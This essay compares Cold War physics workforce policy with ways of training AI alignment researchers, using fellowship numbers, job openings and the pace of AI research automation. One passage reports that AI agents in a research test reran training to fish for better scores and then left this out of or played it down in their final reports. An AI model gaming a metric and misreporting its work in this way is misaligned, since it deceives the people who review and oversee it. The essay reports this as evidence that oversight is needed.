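Federal student loans probably widened access to college because some able students could not afford it. Newcomers to alignment mostly have degrees already, and the usual courses and fellowships are free or pay them, so loans would help few of them.

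A government could recruit people into AI testing offices by canceling their student debt, as the loan program did for schoolteachers. At the same rate, someone with $50,000 of debt would save $5,000 a year, which is far less than the gap between government pay and pay at a leading AI company. A scholarship that requires government service, as CyberAICorps does, binds its graduates more strongly. Loans look like the least useful of the Cold War mechanisms for alignment.

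### Courses

New school courses after Sputnik improved what pupils learned but did not raise the share who took physics. School courses are also a slow way to produce researchers. A sixteen-year-old who starts a new AI course in 2027 would finish a doctorate in about 2038. Such courses may be worth having for other reasons, but they can't supply alignment researchers in time to help with the AI systems people worry about now.

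Short courses for students and working adults are different because the people who take them are already nearly able to do research. In the 2023 survey by Bergal's team, 60 percent of respondents named at least one program the team was funding among their four biggest influences, though the team had found some respondents through those programs.

The share of pupils taking physics rose only after schools changed their rules, which suggests that course requirements matter more than teaching materials. A computer science department that required machine learning students to spend a few weeks on alignment would reach people who would never join a reading group. This is a low-confidence guess based on one school subject. Since alignment already has too many applicants, the main benefit might be that more engineers at AI companies would recognize safety problems.

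### Grants, departments and established scientists

Federal research grants probably added more scientists in the 1960s than the new fellowships did. The grants worked because professors could expect the money to continue and had students to spend it on. Alignment professors also have students, but one-year awards such as AI Forge's don't let them count on continued funding. Longer awards would cost a government nothing extra per student per year, and they have the most evidence behind them of any change AI Forge could make.

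Grants to existing computer science departments would train alignment researchers sooner than new departments would, and would be easier to end. A university that founded an alignment department in 2027 would probably not award its first doctorate until after 2033. Physics departments founded in the 1960s kept producing physicists after the jobs for them had disappeared.

*Industrializing a small field* (2026) goes further and proposes skipping much of the training. The essay's model is Vannevar Bush's work as head of American wartime research. In 1941 British scientists calculated that an atomic bomb needed only kilograms of uranium, not tons as earlier estimated. The head of the American uranium committee locked their report in his safe. The physicist Mark Oliphant flew to the United States and argued the case in person until people listened. Bush obtained money and authority from President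 Roosevelt, then personally recruited four senior figures, including the presidents of MIT and Harvard, and those four brought in many other scientists.

The essay contrasts "pull", in which funders publish a form and wait for applications, with "push", in which they decide what work they need and approach the people best placed to do it. Its main example is verification, or checking that a company or country is keeping an agreement about AI. Verification researchers borrow a model from the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell, in which an opponent will cheat only if the risk of getting caught is low enough. The essay reports finding no sign that an AI safety funder had offered Aumann or Lindell money to work on verification.

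Many of the people who joined astronomy around 1955 probably came from neighboring fields, which gives some support to recruiting established scientists into alignment. These scientists would also bring experience in supervising research, which is what alignment lacks most. If moving a professor and five doctoral students into alignment for two years cost $1.2 million, fifty such groups would cost $60 million, less than half of what Bergal's team gave away in 2025. They would bring the field 50 experienced supervisors and 250 students at once.

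The wartime comparison also makes the plan look more promising than it is. Bush had a president's backing in a world war, and the physicists already knew a good deal about the problem he wanted them to solve. A cryptographer in 2026 can turn down the work, and might doubt that alignment has well-posed questions. Some who accept will keep doing their old work under a new label, which is hard for a funder to detect. The British Alignment Project already funds several leading cryptographers, though according to the essay only one of those grants is explicitly aimed at verification.

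Multi-year grants to established researchers look like the most promising mechanism because they add supervisors and posts at the same time. Confidence in this is moderate because the evidence that grants train people is good, but the evidence that they can move a professor into a new field comes from unusual times.

### Numbers: too few trainees or too few jobs

Physicists left research in the 1970s because universities and agencies stopped creating posts, not because they lacked training. The available figures allow only a rough answer to whether alignment research is also limited by jobs rather than training.

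The fellowships expected to produce 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026. If the total were 2,250 and a fifth of the places went to people doing a second program, about 1,800 different people would finish one. The number of openings depends on the size and growth of the field. The totals in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* imply growth of about 40 percent a year since 2022, compared with a long-run average of 21 percent for technical researchers. The table also allows for the count having missed two-thirds of the field, and assumes that 5 percent of people leave each year.

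| Size of the field | Growth a year | Openings a year | New fellows per opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,100 | 21% | 286 | 6.3 |
| 1,100 | 40% | 495 | 3.6 |
| 3,300 | 21% | 858 | 2.1 |
| 3,300 | 40% | 1,485 | 1.2 |
| 1,100 | none | 55 | 33 |
| 3,300 | none | 165 | 11 |

Even the most favorable row has more fellows than openings, and some openings will go to experienced people who never did a fellowship. Some fellows will return to university, so the real competition is a little milder than in the table. But the limit is clearly how many people the field can hire. The last two rows are invented cases in which growth stops, and they show that nearly all the openings come from growth, as they did in physics before 1968.

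Supervisors are scarce partly because programs are selective. MATS accepted every mentor who applied in summer 2022, but only 27 percent of those who applied for its winter 2026 program. Other programs could use some of the mentors MATS rejected, though some may have been too junior or proposed unsuitable projects. Using them might lower quality, and nobody has measured that risk.

This matters for the best argument for more training, which Bergal calls the multiplier effect. Suppose a researcher can either do some research or spend the same time persuading an equally talented friend to take it up for life. Persuading the friend is usually better, because the field gains a whole career. Bergal notes that this depends on how good the researcher's own work would have been and how easy people are to persuade, and she uses her surveys and stories to argue that persuading them is fairly easy.

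The argument also depends on whether the field has room for the friend. If the friend takes a post that another good applicant would have filled, the field gains only the difference between what the two would contribute. If the friend starts an organization that employs ten people, the field gains ten posts. The argument is therefore strong for founders, research managers and supervisors, and weak for a typical junior researcher.

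Bergal's practical advice fits this better than the general argument does. She thinks many of the people now joining large safety organizations should instead found or help build organizations that bring others in. Any junior posts they gave up would be easy to refill. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the research nonprofit Redwood Research, told her he didn't know how many of these people could do it, but that those who could should seriously consider it. MATS added a track for founders in its autumn 2026 cohort, a sensible response to a shortage of jobs.

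Money may loosen the limit. Commenters on Bergal's essay expect large donations from Anthropic's staff, and *Industrializing a small field* also predicts a wave of funding. More money would create jobs, but 1960s physics shows the danger of jobs that exist only because budgets are growing. Durable jobs would help alignment more than anything else a funder could pay for. This conclusion holds in every row of the table, so it deserves fairly high confidence despite the table's rough inputs.

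### Direction: alignment work or more capable AI

NDEA loans did little to steer borrowers toward science. Alignment programs steer much better at the start, because they choose people for their interest in the subject and give them an alignment project. Keeping them in the field is harder, because the skills of an alignment researcher, such as training models and running experiments on them, are mostly those that AI companies need to make models more capable.

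*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, a tally of fellowship alumni, found that about 17 had stayed in the field for each one who had joined a leading AI company outside its safety teams. At the same rates, about 1,440 of 1,800 fellows would work in alignment and about 80 would work on making AI more capable.

The ratio comes from a single look at each person's career, and the analysis lists how many alumni remain after one, two or three years as an open question. If 5 percent of the people in alignment moved to capability work each year, then after five years the 1,440 in alignment would shrink to about 1,110 and the 80 in capability work would grow to about 410, a ratio of less than three to one. The 5 percent is hypothetical, and nobody has published the actual rate, but even a modest yearly drift would lower the ratio substantially.

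Even three to one may be a good result. A company that hires an alignment fellow for capability work would usually have found someone else almost as good, so the harm is also only the difference between the two candidates. The programs would do more harm than good only if each person who moved sped up AI by much more than one alignment researcher helps to make it safe. Someone could believe this if they think that alignment research mostly fails, or that a few exceptional people account for most progress in AI.

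Former fellows can also start companies. In the discussion of the MATS acceptance rates, one participant knew of only two startups from the AI safety community that sell practice tasks for training more capable models. Another offered to bet that many more would appear within a year or two, because this business only recently became very profitable.

Restricting fellowships to certain subjects would work less well for alignment than it did for the Defense Department, where 95 percent of fellows stayed in their own fields. An alignment researcher can join a capability team and keep nearly all the value of their training, while an oceanographer who changes fields loses much of it. The Atomic Energy Commission had jobs for the physicists it supported, which is a more promising model. For alignment, this would require enough jobs at nonprofits, universities and government testing offices, at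 salaries that people with families can accept.

Jobs would also keep alignment researchers from moving to AI companies to do the work they had hoped to make safer, which will be the best alternative for many of them if the job market for alignment collapses. Physics did not have this problem, because the physicists who left the field in the 1970s mostly used their training in other technical work.

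### Time: a doctorate against the pace of AI

The training lag is a greater problem for alignment than it was for physics, because the subject is changing and AI may take over part of the research.

According to *Automating AI Research* (2026), from Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI, METR measures the first change by the length of the software tasks that the best AI models succeed at about half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to complete it.

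| Year | Model | Length of task |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
| 2024 | o1 | 40 minutes |
| 2025 | GPT-5.2 | about 6 hours |
| 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours |

The length grew 1,440-fold in about four years, doubling roughly every four and a half months. At that pace, it grows by about half during a twelve-week fellowship. Over a five-and-a-half-year doctorate, it would reach more than a century of human work, but that is too far to extend the trend. A new doctoral student can't know what AI will be able to do by the time they finish.

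These figures come from test tasks, and real work is messier. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on METR's measure with what OpenAI and Google report about AI use inside their own companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. At the pace in the table, a 40-fold gap amounts to a delay of about two years. Naam also found that the gap was widening, so the delay could be longer.

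Two experiments tested more directly whether AI can do research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI use, and additional computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote those papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

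The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed ideas much like those of the human researchers, then dismissed them after trying them on small or artificial datasets. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. When AI reviewers criticized their drafts, they added caveats and carried on. A second run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in nearly all the same ways.

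The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and had their own ideas about the right approach. Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents would succeed. But both papers clearly failed, and they failed because of errors in judgment, the skill that alignment employers say is hardest to hire for.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave AI agents a measurable target. The agents had to invent a training method that matched a recent human one they had never seen. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement, after an adjustment for its slower training, and Claude Fable 5 achieved none. Newer models that already knew about the human method did better but did not match it.

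The agents' reports were also misleading. Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final report mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Someone had to check all of it, and if AI does more research each year, demand for people who can spot such problems should grow, at least until AI systems can reliably check each other.

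Both tests used questions about making AI work better, and alignment may differ. Agents already do well on the alignment problems that can be scored automatically. Kirgis and colleagues list a project in which AI agents beat a human baseline at using weak models to supervise the training of stronger ones, a standard alignment problem. Much of the other work, such as deciding whether a model is hiding something, has no agreed score and will probably stay with people for longer.

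It may not be much longer. Owen and Bye call recent progress "exceptionally fast", and the models in both experiments already have successors. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that these abilities were also becoming harder to measure. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR found no bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic from speeding up further, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace.

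A simple calculation shows how long human researchers would need to stay useful for a doctorate to beat a fellowship. Suppose a fellow is ready after one year and then produces one unit of research a year. A doctoral student produces half a unit a year for five and a half years, then *k* units a year. If people remain useful for *T* years from the start, the two are equal when

*T* − 1 = 2.75 + *k* × (*T* − 5.5)

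| Output of a new PhD compared with a fellow (*k*) | Years until the doctorate catches up | Date, if both start in autumn 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 9 | late 2036 |
| 2 times | 7.25 | early 2035 |
| 3 times | 6.4 | early 2034 |

If fellows learn on the job, these dates would move later. But a doctoral student can leave early if the field changes, as Hobbhahn did, so starting a doctorate is less risky than committing to finish one. If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, the fellowship is much the better choice, and even a fellow who starts that autumn may be too late to do much research before AI overtakes people. If their forecast is ten years too early, a field that has trained no new PhDs will be worse off.

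People who work on recruitment disagree about how much this delay matters. One commenter on Bergal's essay guessed that about half of people who start in AI safety in the next year will always lag behind the best AI systems at research. Others replied that policy and communication matter more than research, and that newcomers often do useful work within a year. Bergal worries about the delay mainly for high school students.

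A funder unsure of the date should pay mostly for short training and for moving experienced people, and keep some doctoral places as insurance against a later date. Even a few expensive doctoral places are worth funding, because students produce research while they train. This is a judgment under uncertainty, and a funder who is confident about 2027 should reject the doctoral part.

### Where the comparison breaks down

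Cold War physics is a useful comparison for AI alignment because both fields grew faster than their supply of supervisors and depended on budgets that could stop growing. Crowded physics departments favored topics that made convenient dissertations. Twelve-week fellowships similarly favor questions that one person can answer with a few experiments, even if other questions matter more.

The comparison with the Cold War is weakest on who funds and employs people. After 1958 an American physicist could find work in more than a hundred university departments, in government laboratories or in industry. In alignment, a few companies hold the most capable models and many of the best-paid jobs, and Coefficient Giving probably supplies well over half of the charitable money. If a handful of organizations changed their minds, they could hurt alignment as much as several separate cuts hurt physics around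 1970.

Research funding was also concentrated during the Cold War. Military agencies and the Atomic Energy Commission supplied nearly all the money for academic physics research in the early 1950s, and the field flourished on it. But physicists were building things their sponsors wanted, whereas oversight researchers are supposed to find faults in the products of the companies that employ them or give them access. METR's assessment of Anthropic went ahead because Anthropic allowed it, and Anthropic decided which evidence the public could see.

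A government could secure outside researchers' access to AI models more easily than a private funder could, because it could require companies to grant it. It could also pay for permanent testing posts that don't depend on the companies' goodwill. After 1957 the U.S. government paid for physicists' accelerators as well as their fellowships. Without secure access to models, newly trained oversight researchers would be like nuclear physicists whose accelerators belonged to a few firms that could refuse to let them in.
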